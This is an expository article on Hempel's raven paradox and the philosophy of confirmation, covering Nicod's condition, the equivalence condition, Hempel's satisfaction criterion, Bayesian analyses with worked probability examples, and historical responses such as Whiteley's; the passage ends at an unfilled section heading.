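# The paradoxes of confirmation: black ravens, red fire trucks and the support of universal hypotheses

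## What is the raven paradox?

The raven paradox is a puzzle in the philosophy of science about what counts as evidence for a general claim. It usually starts from the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A black raven seems to give this hypothesis some support, and a red fire truck seems to have no bearing on it. Yet two plausible rules about evidence, together with elementary logic, imply that the fire truck supports the hypothesis too, as does a green leaf or anything else that is neither black nor a raven. The best-known statement of the puzzle is in the philosopher Carl Gustav Hempel's *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)* (1945), and many philosophers call the puzzle Hempel's paradox or the paradox of confirmation.

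Someone who believes that all ravens are black also believes that anything not black is not a raven, since these are two ways of stating one belief. A black raven supports the first wording because it is a raven and it is black. By the same standard, a red fire truck supports the second wording because it is not black and it is not a raven. If both wordings express a single belief, then whatever supports one supports the other, and the fire truck is evidence about the colour of ravens. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman joked in 1955 about the "prospects for indoor ornithology", since this reasoning apparently lets someone study ravens without going outside to look at any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* still uses the phrase in its account of the paradox.

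The same argument works for other universal hypotheses, such as "all sodium salts burn yellow", which is why it troubled people who wanted a general theory of evidence. Hempel observed that scientists often agree on whether a finding favours a hypothesis without any explicit theory behind the judgement, just as people draw valid deductive conclusions without stating rules of logic. Logicians had already written down the rules of deduction, but nobody had produced a satisfactory set for evidence, and Hempel meant to supply one. The paradox followed from two rules that he thought sound.

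### Universal hypotheses and confirmation

"All ravens are black" is a universal hypothesis, a claim that everything with one property has another. Its general form is "all F are G", where F is being a raven and G is being black. Philosophers usually abbreviate the raven hypothesis as H. In the literature on the paradox, an "instance" of a universal hypothesis nearly always means an object with both properties, so a black raven is an instance of H. Formal logic uses the word slightly differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* points out that the conditional sentence "if this object is a raven, then it is black" is more properly called an instance, and that sentence is true of a fire truck because a fire truck is not a raven.

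In this literature, to confirm a hypothesis is to give it some support, however little, whereas in everyday English a confirmed report is a settled one. Hempel explained the difference between confirming and proving with the law of gravitation. The law covers infinitely many possible cases, many of them in the future or the irretrievable past, so no finite set of observations could verify it conclusively, but observations that agree with it can still support it. Disconfirming is likewise weaker than refuting. A long, fruitless search for an undiscovered chemical element may weaken the hypothesis that the element exists without refuting it. One non-black raven would refute H, but no number of black ravens would prove it unless someone had checked every raven.

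Strictly, the evidence for a hypothesis is a description of an object, although it is convenient to say that the object itself confirms the hypothesis. Vranas (2003), in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, cites Hempel's 1967 example of a black crow that has an albino sister. The description "a black crow" supports the hypothesis that all crows are black, but the description "a crow with an albino sister" refutes it. So the claim about the fire truck concerns a report that some object is neither black nor a raven, which leaves out the further information that the object is red and a truck.

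Vranas warns against assuming that a report that confirms a hypothesis will still confirm it whatever information we add. On that assumption, the report "this is a green leaf and that is a white raven" would confirm H because of the leaf, even though the white raven refutes H.

### Four kinds of object

The contrapositive of "all F are G" is "everything that is not G is not F". For H it is "everything non-black is a non-raven". The two sentences are logically equivalent, which means that one cannot be true while the other is false. Sorting objects by the two properties makes this easy to see. In *The Paradoxes of Confirmation*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1965) divided objects into four classes, with each object belonging to exactly one.

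| Kind of object | Example | "All ravens are black" | "Everything non-black is a non-raven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | an ordinary raven | compatible, and an instance | compatible |
| Non-black raven | an albino raven | **refuted** | **refuted** |
| Black non-raven | a lump of coal | compatible | compatible |
| Non-black non-raven | a red fire truck | compatible | compatible, and an instance |

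"All ravens are black" (H) is equivalent to its contrapositive, "everything non-black is a non-raven", because both are false if the world contains a non-black raven and both are true if it doesn't. "All black things are ravens" is easy to confuse with the contrapositive, but it is not equivalent to H, because a lump of coal makes it false but is consistent with H.

The table also shows where the paradox comes from. H and its contrapositive are false in exactly the same case, but they have different instances. A black raven is an instance only of H, and a red fire truck is an instance only of the contrapositive.

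### The derivation

The argument needs two rules, the equivalence condition and Nicod's condition, which is named after the French philosopher Jean Nicod. As Vranas states it, Nicod's condition is that for any object and any properties F and G, the proposition that the object has both F and G confirms the proposition that every F has G. The equivalence condition is that whatever confirms a statement also confirms every statement logically equivalent to it. Fitelson (2006) explains in *The Paradox of Confirmation* that two equivalent hypotheses lead to exactly the same predictions, so anything that is evidence for one should be evidence for the other.

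Fitelson sets out the derivation in three steps, which read as follows for the fire truck.

1. The truck is non-black and a non-raven. By Nicod's condition, with "non-black" as F and "non-raven" as G, it confirms "everything non-black is a non-raven".
2. "Everything non-black is a non-raven" is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black".
3. By the equivalence condition, the truck therefore confirms "all ravens are black".

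The paradoxical conclusion is that a non-black non-raven confirms H. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both conditions and the equivalence in step 2 must also accept this conclusion.

Most of the surprise comes from step 1. People who agree that instances confirm generalisations tend to be thinking of cases like black ravens or white swans. But Nicod's condition covers *any* properties, and "non-black" and "non-raven" are properties too, at least in the sense that every object either has them or lacks them. Someone could accept that black ravens support H but hesitate to accept that non-black non-ravens support a generalisation about non-black things. Several of the later responses are based on that hesitation.

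### Nicod's condition and Nicod's criterion

Nicod's criterion is a stronger claim than Nicod's condition. Nicod wrote that the presence of B in a case of A is favourable to the law "A entails B", and that its absence is unfavourable. He thought it conceivable that facts could bear directly on a law only in these two ways. Hempel turned this into a rule under which an object that is F and G confirms "all F are G", one that is F and not G disconfirms it, and one that is not F is neutral, or irrelevant. Hempel noted that he had added the clause about neutral objects himself, though it fits Nicod's suggestion that there are no other direct influences.

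Nicod's condition keeps only the criterion's claim that objects with both properties confirm the hypothesis, and leaves everything else open. The criterion contradicts the equivalence condition, because it lets the same object confirm one of two equivalent sentences and be neutral towards the other. A black raven confirms H but is neutral towards the contrapositive, because it is not a non-black thing, while a fire truck confirms the contrapositive but is neutral towards H. Von Wright counted this clash as a paradox in its own right. Nicod's condition is consistent with the equivalence condition, but what they jointly imply is hard to believe.

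Hempel found a still odder consequence of the criterion, which is that any universal hypothesis has an equivalent wording that nothing could confirm. For H it is "whatever is both a raven and not black is both a raven and not a raven". Nothing can be both a raven and not a raven, so this sentence is true only if there are no non-black ravens, which is equivalent to H. An instance of it would have to be both a raven and not a raven, so by the criterion nothing can confirm H in this wording, though black ravens confirm it in its usual wording. Hempel concluded that being an instance is not *necessary* for confirming a hypothesis. He still accepted Nicod's condition, that being an instance is sufficient.

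He did restrict the condition to hypotheses about objects taken singly, because in his view it fails for some hypotheses about pairs. His example uses an abstract relation, but liking works as well. Consider the hypothesis "for any two people, if they do not both like each other, then the first likes the second and the second does not like the first". This has to hold whichever person comes first, so it can be true only if everyone likes everyone else. Suppose Ann likes Bob and Bob does not like Ann. The pair Ann and Bob satisfies both halves of the hypothesis, so by the condition it should confirm it, yet it refutes it because Bob does not like Ann. H concerns ravens one at a time, so the restriction does not affect it.

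### Support as a change in probability

So far, we have treated confirmation as a yes-or-no matter. Many responses to the paradox depend on *how much* an observation supports a hypothesis, which philosophers measure with probabilities. An example with sweets will introduce the three notions needed to follow these responses.

A shop sells two kinds of bag, each with ten sweets. A yellow-label bag holds eight lemon sweets and two mints. A green-label bag holds four lemon sweets and six mints. One bag in five on the shelf is a yellow-label bag. A customer picks a bag at random and finds that its label has fallen off. Before opening it, the customer should give the hypothesis that it is a yellow-label bag a probability of 0.2. This is the hypothesis's prior probability, its probability before the observation in question.

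The customer now takes out one sweet without looking, and it is lemon. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. The probability of a lemon sweet is 0.8 supposing the bag has a yellow label, and 0.4 supposing it has a green one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, which here is 0.8/0.4 = 2.

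Suppose a hundred customers have one bag each. Twenty have yellow-label bags, and about sixteen of them draw a lemon sweet. Eighty have green-label bags, and about thirty-two of them draw a lemon sweet. Of the forty-eight customers who draw lemon, sixteen, or one in three, have a yellow-label bag, so drawing a lemon sweet raises the probability of the yellow-label hypothesis from 0.2 to about 0.33. A mint would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one third, and would lower the probability to about 0.08.

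Fitelson states the general definition: evidence confirms a hypothesis, given background knowledge, if adding the evidence to that knowledge makes the hypothesis more probable. As long as the prior probability is neither 0 nor 1, this is equivalent to a likelihood ratio above 1. If the ratio is below 1, the evidence disconfirms the hypothesis, and if it is exactly 1, the probability stays the same. In the example, the background knowledge includes the contents of the two kinds of bag and their shares of the shelf. A customer who did not know these could not tell whether a lemon sweet confirmed or disconfirmed the hypothesis.

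Under this definition, any rise in probability counts as confirmation, however small. If the likelihood ratio had been 1.0001, the customer's probability would have gone from 0.2 to about 0.200016, and the observation would still have confirmed the hypothesis. So someone who grants that a fire truck confirms H in this sense may be granting only a negligible rise in H's probability.

### The first publications

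Nicod's remarks on laws and their instances appeared in his 1924 book on induction, and an English translation followed in 1930. Hempel came close to the paradox in 1937, in a French article on the problem of truth for the journal *Theoria*. He later wrote that he had already pointed out there, "in substance", that Nicod's criterion makes confirmation depend on how a hypothesis is worded. Fitelson therefore dates the paradox to 1937, but Vranas, who investigated its origins, finds only a foreshadowing in that article.

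According to Vranas, *On confirmation*, by the Polish logician Hosiasson-Lindenbaum (1940), was the first paper to state the paradox in full. She attributed it to Hempel but gave no reference, and Hempel later mentioned discussions with her. Her example was "every kitchen salt is soluble in water" and its contrapositive, that no substance insoluble in water is kitchen salt. She also laid down four axioms for a numerical degree of confirmation, which imply that equivalent sentences always have the same degree, and used them to outline the first probabilistic answer to the paradox. She wrote from Vilna, now Vilnius, where she had taken refuge after the German invasion of Poland, and she died there in 1942 after the Gestapo arrested her.

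Hempel (1943) gave his first full statement of the paradox in *A Purely Syntactical Definition of Confirmation*, using swans as the example. He considered the hypothesis that all swans are white and an object that is neither a swan nor white. He expected that many people would call the object neutral towards the hypothesis and yet count it in favour of the contrapositive. He concluded that some natural ideas about evidence are incompatible, so any exact theory would have to give some of them up. Hempel introduced the ravens in his 1945 article, with a red pencil, a green leaf and a yellow cow as evidence that all ravens are black. Twenty years later, von Wright called that article the classic treatment and believed that Hempel had also coined the name "paradoxes of confirmation".

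### The possible ways out

Sprenger (2020), in *Hempel and Confirmation Theory*, presents the paradox as three individually plausible claims that cannot all be true: Nicod's condition, the equivalence condition, and the intuition that non-black non-ravens do not confirm H. Resolving it requires rejecting at least one claim and explaining why it seemed right.

One can reject the intuition and accept the paradoxical conclusion. Hempel did so, and attributed the apparent paradox to knowledge that people tacitly bring to the example. The conclusion is also accepted in the standard solution by Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. On this view the fire truck supports H, but only minutely, because the world contains vastly more non-black things than ravens.

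One can reject Nicod's condition, at least in its unrestricted form. The American philosopher W. V. Quine held in 1969 that instances confirm a hypothesis only when its properties mark out natural kinds, and he denied that "non-black" and "non-raven" do. The British statistician I. J. Good also challenged the condition, describing circumstances in which even a black raven would lower the probability of H.

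One can reject or modify the equivalence condition. Vranas lists some twenty works that bear on the question. Anyone who rejects or modifies the condition has to explain how evidence could favour a hypothesis in one wording but not in another.

Finally, one can dispute step 2 of the derivation by changing the logic or the reading of "all". In classical logic, "all ravens are black" is true if there are no ravens. If the sentence also implies that ravens exist, and its contrapositive implies instead that non-black things exist, the two are no longer equivalent, and a fire truck that supports one need not support the other. Hosiasson-Lindenbaum considered this reading in 1940 and replied that the paradox persists for anyone who reads "every" without the implication of existence. Other philosophers take H as a law of nature, which is stronger than the statement that no raven happens to be non-black,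 and deny that a law must be equivalent to its contrapositive.

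## Does everything consistent with a universal hypothesis support it?

The derivation with the red fire truck applies only to things that are neither black nor ravens, but Hempel noticed that the same two conditions imply that every object except a non-black raven confirms H. H is equivalent to the sentence "anything that is or is not a raven is either a non-raven or black". Every object is or is not a raven, so an object is an instance of this sentence if it is either a non-raven or black. Lumps of coal, black ravens, fire trucks and the planet Neptune are all instances. By Nicod's condition they confirm this sentence, and by the equivalence condition they also confirm H.

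Hempel thought this less strange than it looks. He argued that "all sodium salts burn yellow" restricts every object, though people tend to take it as a claim only about sodium salts. It is true only if each object either is not a sodium salt or burns yellow. Similarly, H rules out only non-black ravens, and every other object conforms to it. Von Wright said more bluntly that one may count even a table as confirming H, simply because the table does not falsify it.

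Conforming to a hypothesis may not be the same as supporting it. Suppose a detective suspects that everyone who took part in a bank robbery had a key to the vault. A pensioner in Peru conforms to this hypothesis because he had nothing to do with the robbery, but few detectives would count him as evidence for it. To settle whether conforming is enough, we need a definition of confirmation.

### Conditions on a definition

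One popular idea is that evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis correctly predicts it. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, made this a definition, on which a report confirms a hypothesis if we can split the report into two parts and deduce the second from the first together with the hypothesis, but not from the first alone. For example, a report that a piece of metal was heated and expanded confirms "all metals expand when heated", because we can deduce the expansion from the hypothesis and the fact that the metal was heated, but not from that fact alone.

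The fire truck passes this test, because "this is not black" and H together imply that it is not a raven. The lump of coal fails, because "this is black" and H imply nothing about whether it is a raven, and "this is not a raven" and H imply nothing about its colour. So the original paradox still arises under this definition, but Hempel's extension of it to coal does not.

Hempel rejected the definition of confirmation in terms of prediction as too narrow. Many scientific hypotheses don't lead from one observation to another by deduction alone. One example is a hypothesis about all objects that attract every piece of iron. Before we can use it to predict something about a particular bar, we have to accept that the bar attracts every piece of iron. No finite number of trials implies that, so we accept it because the trials confirm it. A definition in terms of prediction would therefore have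 to use the notion of confirmation, which makes it circular.

He then laid down three conditions that any adequate definition should satisfy:

- The entailment condition: a report confirms whatever logically follows from it. "This is black" confirms "this is black or grey".
- The consequence condition: if a report confirms every sentence in some set, it also confirms whatever follows from those sentences together.
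- The consistency condition: unless a report contradicts itself, it is logically compatible with all the hypotheses it confirms, taken together.

The equivalence condition is a special case of the consequence condition, because equivalent sentences follow from each other.

The prediction definition violates the consequence condition. If we can deduce a prediction from a hypothesis, we can also deduce it from any stronger hypothesis that entails the first. So on this definition, whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms every stronger one, a rule Hempel called the converse consequence condition. The rule has some appeal, since physicists count the evidence for Kepler's laws of planetary motion as evidence for Newton's law of gravitation. But Hempel showed that adding it to the entailment and consequence conditions makes any report confirm any hypothesis. In his example, the report "this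 is a raven" confirms Hooke's law, which relates the stretching of a spring to the force on it.

1. The report entails itself, so by the entailment condition it confirms "this is a raven".
2. "This is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" is a stronger sentence that entails "this is a raven". By the converse consequence condition, the report confirms it.
3. Hooke's law follows from that stronger sentence. By the consequence condition, the report confirms Hooke's law.

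The argument does not depend on the examples of ravens and springs. Hempel kept the consequence condition and gave up the converse consequence condition. He explained the case of Newton by a special logical link between the theory and the laws that support it. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for example, is roughly the law of gravitation applied to the earth and an object near its surface, whereas Hooke's law has no such connection with ravens.

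In his 1943 paper, Hempel had reached the same result from the seemingly more innocent rule that anything a hypothesis entails supports it. "This is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" entails "this is a raven", so by this rule the second statement confirms the first. By the consequence condition, it again confirms Hooke's law as well.

### The satisfaction criterion

Hempel's own definition, the satisfaction criterion, grew out of a suggestion by Goodman. We restrict the hypothesis to the objects named in the report by working out what it would amount to if nothing else existed. If the report entails this restricted hypothesis, then the report directly confirms the original one.

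When restricted to Ann and Bob, the hypothesis "everybody likes somebody" becomes "Ann likes Ann or Bob, and Bob likes Ann or Bob". The report "Ann likes Bob, and Bob likes himself" names only these two people and entails the restricted hypothesis, so it directly confirms the original one. Nicod's criterion does not apply here, because it covers only hypotheses that can be put in the form "all F are G".

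To satisfy the consequence condition, Hempel added that a report also confirms anything that follows from hypotheses it directly confirms. This extends confirmation to unexamined objects. For example, a report of one black raven directly confirms H, and H implies that the next bird on the fence is black if it is a raven, so the report confirms that too. A report disconfirms a hypothesis if it confirms the hypothesis's denial, and it is neutral if it confirms neither the hypothesis nor its denial.

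Now take the report "this truck is neither black nor a raven". The table applies the criterion to four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Restricted to the truck | Effect of the report |
|---|---|---|
| All ravens are black | If the truck is a raven, it is black | confirms |
| All ravens are white | If the truck is a raven, it is white | confirms |
| There are no ravens | The truck is not a raven | confirms |
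| There is at least one raven | The truck is a raven | disconfirms |

The first two rows depend on how classical logic treats "if". A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The truck is not a raven, so both conditionals are true of it whatever colour they mention. The report would equally confirm that all ravens are purple.

A report that confirms both "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are white" does not thereby violate the consistency condition. The two hypotheses are compatible because both are true if there are no ravens. They would conflict if we added that at least one raven exists, but the report disconfirms that claim.

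The criterion never runs into such a conflict. For any report, we can describe a miniature world that contains only the objects in the report and in which the report is true. Every hypothesis that the report directly confirms is true in this world, and so is everything that follows from those hypotheses. Sentences that are all true in one possible world cannot contradict each other. The truck's miniature world contains no ravens, so every claim that all ravens are a particular colour is true there.

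A black raven confirms that all ravens are black and refutes the claim that they are all white, whereas the truck confirms both. This is because "all ravens are white", restricted to that bird, becomes "if this bird is a raven, it is white", which is false. The criterion has no degrees of support, so it cannot rank the raven above the truck as evidence for H, but this difference is one reason to think a ranking is needed.

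The coal confirms H in a similar way. Its miniature world contains one black object, so the report "this is black" directly confirms "everything is black", and H follows from that. Hempel accepted both results. He argued that if our only relevant evidence were one black object, we could reasonably say it supports even the hypothesis that all objects are black, and therefore also the weaker claim about ravens.

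The criterion applies to reports, and some reports of the truck do not confirm H. The report "this is red and a fire truck" does not entail "if this is a raven, it is black", because logic alone does not rule out that a fire truck is a raven. Stove made this point in *Hempel's Paradox* (1966), using a green leaf as his example. He denied that Hempel's definition makes every non-black non-raven confirm H, a claim he attributed to Hempel himself, among others.

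Stove also noted that adding a neutral fact about a different object can cancel the support, a peculiarity of the definition that he wrote he had never seen anyone else discuss at length. "The truck is not a raven" confirms H, but "the truck is not a raven, and the parcel is heavy" is neutral. Once the parcel appears in the report, the restricted hypothesis includes "if the parcel is a raven, it is black", and nothing in the report settles whether that is true. The weight of a parcel hardly seems relevant to the colour of ravens, so the result looks like a by-product of the method rather than a fact about evidence.

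### Hypotheses that entail the evidence

The probabilistic definition of confirmation gives a different route to Hempel's conclusion. Its starting point is a theorem about hypotheses that entail an observation.

The English philosopher C. D. Broad was looking for a way to justify scientific reasoning. Scientists often deduce consequences from a hypothesis, find that the consequences are true, and conclude that the hypothesis is true. Broad pointed out in *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability* (1918) that this is a formal fallacy, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences. He proposed the weaker conclusion that the hypothesis has become more probable, and showed when that conclusion follows.

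Let H be any hypothesis and E an observation that H entails. We can calculate the probability that both are true in two ways:

- P(H and E) = P(E) × P(H given E)
- P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E given H)

Since H entails E, P(E given H) is 1, and the second line reduces to P(H). Setting the two lines equal and dividing by P(E) gives

P(H given E) = P(H) / P(E).

If a hypothesis H entails an observation E, then P(H|E) = P(H)/P(E), which is greater than P(H) whenever P(H) is above 0 and P(E) is below 1. So the observation confirms the hypothesis unless the hypothesis had probability zero or the observation was already certain.

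Broad's example of a bag of counters illustrates the theorem. Suppose a bag holds nine counters, and every number of white ones from none to nine is equally likely. The hypothesis "All nine are white" then has a prior probability of 1/10. The first counter drawn has a probability of 1/2 of being white, and if it is, the probability of the hypothesis doubles to 2/10. The second counter then has a probability of 2/3 of being white, and if it is, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 3/10. If every counter drawn is white, the probability rises by 1/10 each time and reaches 1 when the bag is empty.

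Broad concluded from the formula that the less probable an observation was beforehand, the more it supports a hypothesis that entails it. He thought this was the truth behind the common view that surprising predictions provide strong support. He also concluded that an observation that already followed from earlier ones adds no support, and that because the prior probability remains a factor, a hypothesis that starts out very improbable may still be improbable after many successful predictions.

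Von Wright called a version of this result the Principal Theorem of Confirmation. He credited the original proofs, which differ slightly, to Broad, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) and Nicod (1924).

The theorem applies directly to H, since "all ravens are black" entails that any given object is not a non-black raven. Suppose someone gives H a probability of 0.5 and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that some object, which could be anything, is a non-black raven. If they learn only that it is not one, the probability of H rises to 0.5 divided by 0.999999, or about 0.5000005. The object therefore confirms H, but only by about half a millionth.

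E also cannot support H if E is already certain. Someone who knows that the object is a fire truck already knows that it is not a non-black raven, so P(E) is 1 and the probability of H is unchanged. Von Wright proved a corresponding result for any object already known not to be a raven. He called such confirmations "paradoxical" rather than "genuine" because they cannot change the probability of the hypothesis.

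The theorem closely resembles a rule that Hempel rejected in 1943, that a hypothesis gains support from anything it entails. But it does not imply that a raven confirms Hooke's law, because probabilistic confirmation violates the consequence condition. Suppose that Hooke's law has a probability of 0.9, that the next bird has a probability of 0.1 of being a raven, and that the two are independent. The sentence "the next bird is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" has a probability of 0.09. If the bird is a raven, the probability of this sentence rises to 0.9, while that of Hooke's law stays at 0.9. The combined sentence became more probable only because the observation settled one part of it.

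So evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without raising the probability of everything that follows from it. Likewise, H can become more probable when we rule out one possible counterexample, even if we learn nothing about the ravens we have not seen.

The probabilistic definition also violates the consistency condition, and here it seems to give the better result. A few measurements of two related quantities may fit several curves, and it is natural to think that they support all of those curves over the ones they rule out, even though at most one can be correct. Hempel discussed this case in 1945 but kept the condition. Sprenger reports that Hempel conceded in a 1965 postscript that the condition might be too strong.

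### Bare reports and full reports

The theorem covers only evidence that the hypothesis entails. H entails that an object is not a non-black raven, but not that it is a shoe, a fire truck, or even a non-raven. For a fuller report such as "this is a black shoe", P(E given H) is less than 1, and the likelihood ratio may be above or below 1, depending on background knowledge.

A raffle shows how it can fall below 1. There are two boxes of a hundred tickets each. The first holds fifty gold prize tickets and fifty blanks. The second holds nine gold prize tickets, one silver prize ticket and ninety blanks. Someone picks a box by tossing a coin and considers the hypothesis "all the prize tickets in this box are gold", which is true of the first box and false of the second. They draw one ticket at random, and it is a blank.

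The blank conforms to the hypothesis, because only a silver ticket would violate it. If the person learns only that the ticket is not the silver one, the theorem applies. The probability of this report is 1 for the first box and 0.99 for the second, or 0.995 overall, so the probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.995, or about 0.503. But the person has learned that the ticket is a blank, which has a probability of 0.5 for the first box and 0.9 for the second, or 0.7 overall. The probability that the box is the first one and the ticket is a blank is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the full description lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36.

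The full figure is the one to use. Sprenger notes that Hempel stressed the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's requirement of total evidence, according to which we should judge the support for a hypothesis by all the evidence we have. Someone who knows that the ticket is a blank cannot reason only from the fact that it isn't silver.

A black shoe can count against H in the same way. Suppose the number of ravens and the number of black things do not depend on whether H is true. Then slightly fewer black things are non-ravens if H is true, so finding a black non-raven at random counts slightly against H. Even an instance of H can lower its probability, as a black raven does in Good's example, which has a structure much like the raffle's.

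The satisfaction criterion cannot account for such cases. If a report about an object entails the restricted hypothesis, it still does when further facts about that object are added, so under this criterion those facts can never reduce the support.

This also exposes a gap in Hempel's step from the odd sentence to coal. Any object that is either a non-raven or black is an instance of "anything that is or is not a raven is either a non-raven or black". Strictly, then, Nicod's condition shows only that the report "this is either a non-raven or black" confirms H. That report is equivalent to "this is not a non-black raven", and "this is black and not a raven" contains more information. To conclude that the more informative report also confirms H, we must assume that a confirming report still confirms H whatever information we add to it, an assumption Vranas warned against.

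## Why did Hempel accept the paradoxical conclusion?

Hempel accepted that a red fire truck confirms H because he thought every way of avoiding that conclusion was worse. He saw nothing wrong with Nicod's condition for hypotheses about single objects. He defended the equivalence condition by pointing out that scientists use hypotheses as premises for deducing predictions, and that replacing a premise with an equivalent one never makes a valid deduction invalid. Without the equivalence condition, a chemist who had burned many sodium salts could soundly base a prediction on "all sodium salts burn yellow", but not on "whatever does not burn yellow is not a sodium salt", even though the same predictions follow from both.

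The remaining assumption, which people usually make without noticing, is that "all ravens are black" means "for any object, if it is a raven, then it is black", as modern logic renders it. Hempel considered two other renderings that would remove the paradox and rejected both.

### Adding "and there are ravens"

One way of reading universal sentences adds an existence clause to each, so that H becomes "all ravens are black, and there are ravens" and is no longer equivalent to its contrapositive. Universal sentences work this way in Aristotle's logic and often in everyday speech, whereas in modern logic "all mermaids are green" is true because there are no mermaids. Hempel granted that, with the existence clause added, only a black raven could reasonably count as confirming H, so a red fire truck would not.

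Hempel objected to adding existence clauses to universal hypotheses because chemists move freely between "all sodium salts burn yellow" and its contrapositive, and the added clauses would make that step invalid. It is also often unclear what the clause should be. Hempel's example was the hypothesis that anyone who has a positive skin reaction after an injection of a certain test substance has diphtheria. The clause could state that there are people, that some people have had the injection, or that some have had it and reacted, and the hypothesis does not determine which. Other hypotheses do not imply that the things they describe exist. An astrophysicist may work out what would happen under extreme conditions that never occur, and a biologist may conjecture what the offspring of a human and an ape would be like without supposing that anyone will produce one.

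Hempel did find one use for the clause, which his collaborator Paul Oppenheim suggested. Someone who feels that the fire truck is irrelevant may be reading H as implying that ravens exist. Writing out the clause makes that reading explicit, and on that reading the truck is irrelevant.

Even this concession has limited effect. Sprenger (2008), in *Hempel and the Paradoxes of Confirmation*, cites a point that H. G. Alexander made in 1958. Seeing a single black raven establishes that ravens exist, and the only open question is then whether they are all black. Everyone also knows that non-black things exist. For a person who knows both facts, the two expanded hypotheses are again either both true or both false, so the paradox returns.

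### Attaching a field of application

The other change keeps the usual "if" sentence but attaches a label to it, such as "class of ravens", and requires any confirming object to belong to that class. This excludes fire trucks and lumps of coal without implying that anything exists, so it avoids the problem with the astrophysicist's hypothesis.

Hempel replied that scientists never state such a field, and that choosing one would be largely arbitrary. For "all F are G" the obvious choice is the class of F, but he thought this was wrong even for sodium salts. A chemist who holds an unidentified substance in a flame and sees no yellow can use the hypothesis to conclude that the substance contains no sodium salt, so the hypothesis is useful outside the class of sodium salts. Scientists also routinely transform and combine hypotheses without keeping track of fields, so specifying them would complicate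 the logic only to avoid the paradox.

The flame test supports Hempel less than it may seem to. It shows that chemists apply the hypothesis to things that turn out not to be sodium salts, but not that such things are evidence for the hypothesis, which a defender of fields would deny. Hempel needed a case in which a non-salt plainly supports the hypothesis, and he supplied one when he explained why the conclusion seems paradoxical.

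### Two sources of an illusion

Hempel accepted the conclusion as true and called its strangeness a "psychological illusion" with two sources. One is the belief that H is only about ravens. He thought people who believe this confuse their interest in ravens with what they assert, which is a restriction on every object.

The feeling that H is about ravens may be better founded than Hempel allowed. Peden (2019), in *A Conciliatory Answer to the Paradox of the Ravens*, traces it to what people suggest when they assert a generalisation. Someone who asserts "all ravens are black" normally suggests that we can safely predict that a raven will be black. Someone who asserts the contrapositive suggests that we can safely predict that a non-black thing will not be a raven. Although the two sentences are logically equivalent, these policies can differ in reliability when the generalisation is only nearly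 true. Suppose a valley has a thousand ravens, ten of them non-black, and only one other non-black thing. Predicting that a raven is black will be right 99% of the time, but predicting that a non-black thing is not a raven will be right only once in eleven times.

The other source, according to Hempel, is knowledge we bring in without noticing. In his example, someone who wants to support "all sodium salts burn yellow" holds a piece of pure ice in a colourless flame, and the flame does not turn yellow. The ice does not burn yellow and is not a sodium salt, so by the two conditions it confirms the hypothesis, though this seems absurd as chemistry.

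Now suppose the experimenter does not know what the substance is. It fails to turn the flame yellow, and a later analysis shows that it contains no sodium salt. The hypothesis implied this result once the flame had stayed colourless, so the analysis could have refuted it by finding sodium salt. Hempel thought everyone would agree that this result supports the hypothesis.

The only difference between the experiments is that we know beforehand that ice contains no sodium salt. If the flame stays colourless, the hypothesis implies that the ice contains none, which we knew already. If the flame turns yellow, the hypothesis implies nothing further about the ice. Neither outcome could count against the hypothesis, so the experiment with the ice is pointless.

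Hempel concluded that whenever we judge whether a report confirms a hypothesis, we must pretend that the report is all the relevant evidence we have. He called this a "methodological fiction". We break the rule when we picture a fire truck, because we already know that fire trucks are not ravens. He thought that if we are told only that an object is neither black nor a raven, the conclusion no longer seems paradoxical. He also thought the lump of coal seems irrelevant only because we know that plenty of things are not black. Hempel credited Goodman with the basic idea of this analysis and acknowledged the influence of Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's 1940 paper.

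But silent knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Peden cites Israel Scheffler's 1968 observation that most people readily accept that a non-black non-raven confirms "everything non-black is a non-raven", and object only when the hypothesis is "all ravens are black". They know in both cases that a fire truck is not a raven, so if that knowledge made the truck seem irrelevant, it should do so for both wordings. To explain the difference, Hempel would have to appeal to people's belief that H is only about ravens.

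### Whiteley's criticism

The first published objection came within months, when C. H. Whiteley wrote in the April 1945 issue of *Mind* that Hempel's results were "not only paradoxical, but false". In his view, Hempel had confused being an instance of a hypothesis with being evidence for it. He argued that one black raven is an instance of H but no evidence for it, because a black raven would be unsurprising even if H were false. A long series of randomly chosen ravens, all black, is evidence, because it would be unlikely if some ravens were not black. Whiteley added that instances of the contrapositive never support it, however many we collect, because it is about the negative conditions of being non-black and being a non-raven.

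Hempel (1946), in *A Note on the Paradoxes of Confirmation*, replied that Whiteley had not defined "instance". On the natural definition, equivalent sentences have different instances. Whiteley had written that we need to know only the fact and the hypothesis to tell whether the fact is an instance of the hypothesis, but on this definition we would also need to know how the hypothesis is worded.

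Hempel answered that one case and a series of cases differ only in degree, so if several black ravens can support H, a single one can too. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that if H is false, nine ravens in ten are black. The likelihood ratio for one randomly chosen raven that turns out to be black is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and for twenty such ravens it is about 8. A single black raven is therefore weak evidence for H, but Whiteley treats it as no evidence.

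Hempel replied to the point about negative conditions that being negative is a feature of words rather than of properties. Suppose a language has the word "bright" for everything that is not black and "stranger" for everything that is not a raven. Its speakers would state the contrapositive without negation, as "all bright things are strangers", but would need two negations to state H, as "whatever is not a stranger is not bright". This defeats Whiteley's distinction as he drew it, but not the idea that black things or ravens resemble one another in a way that non-black things and non-ravens do not. Quine later based his own response on that idea.

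### The conflict with Hempel's own definition

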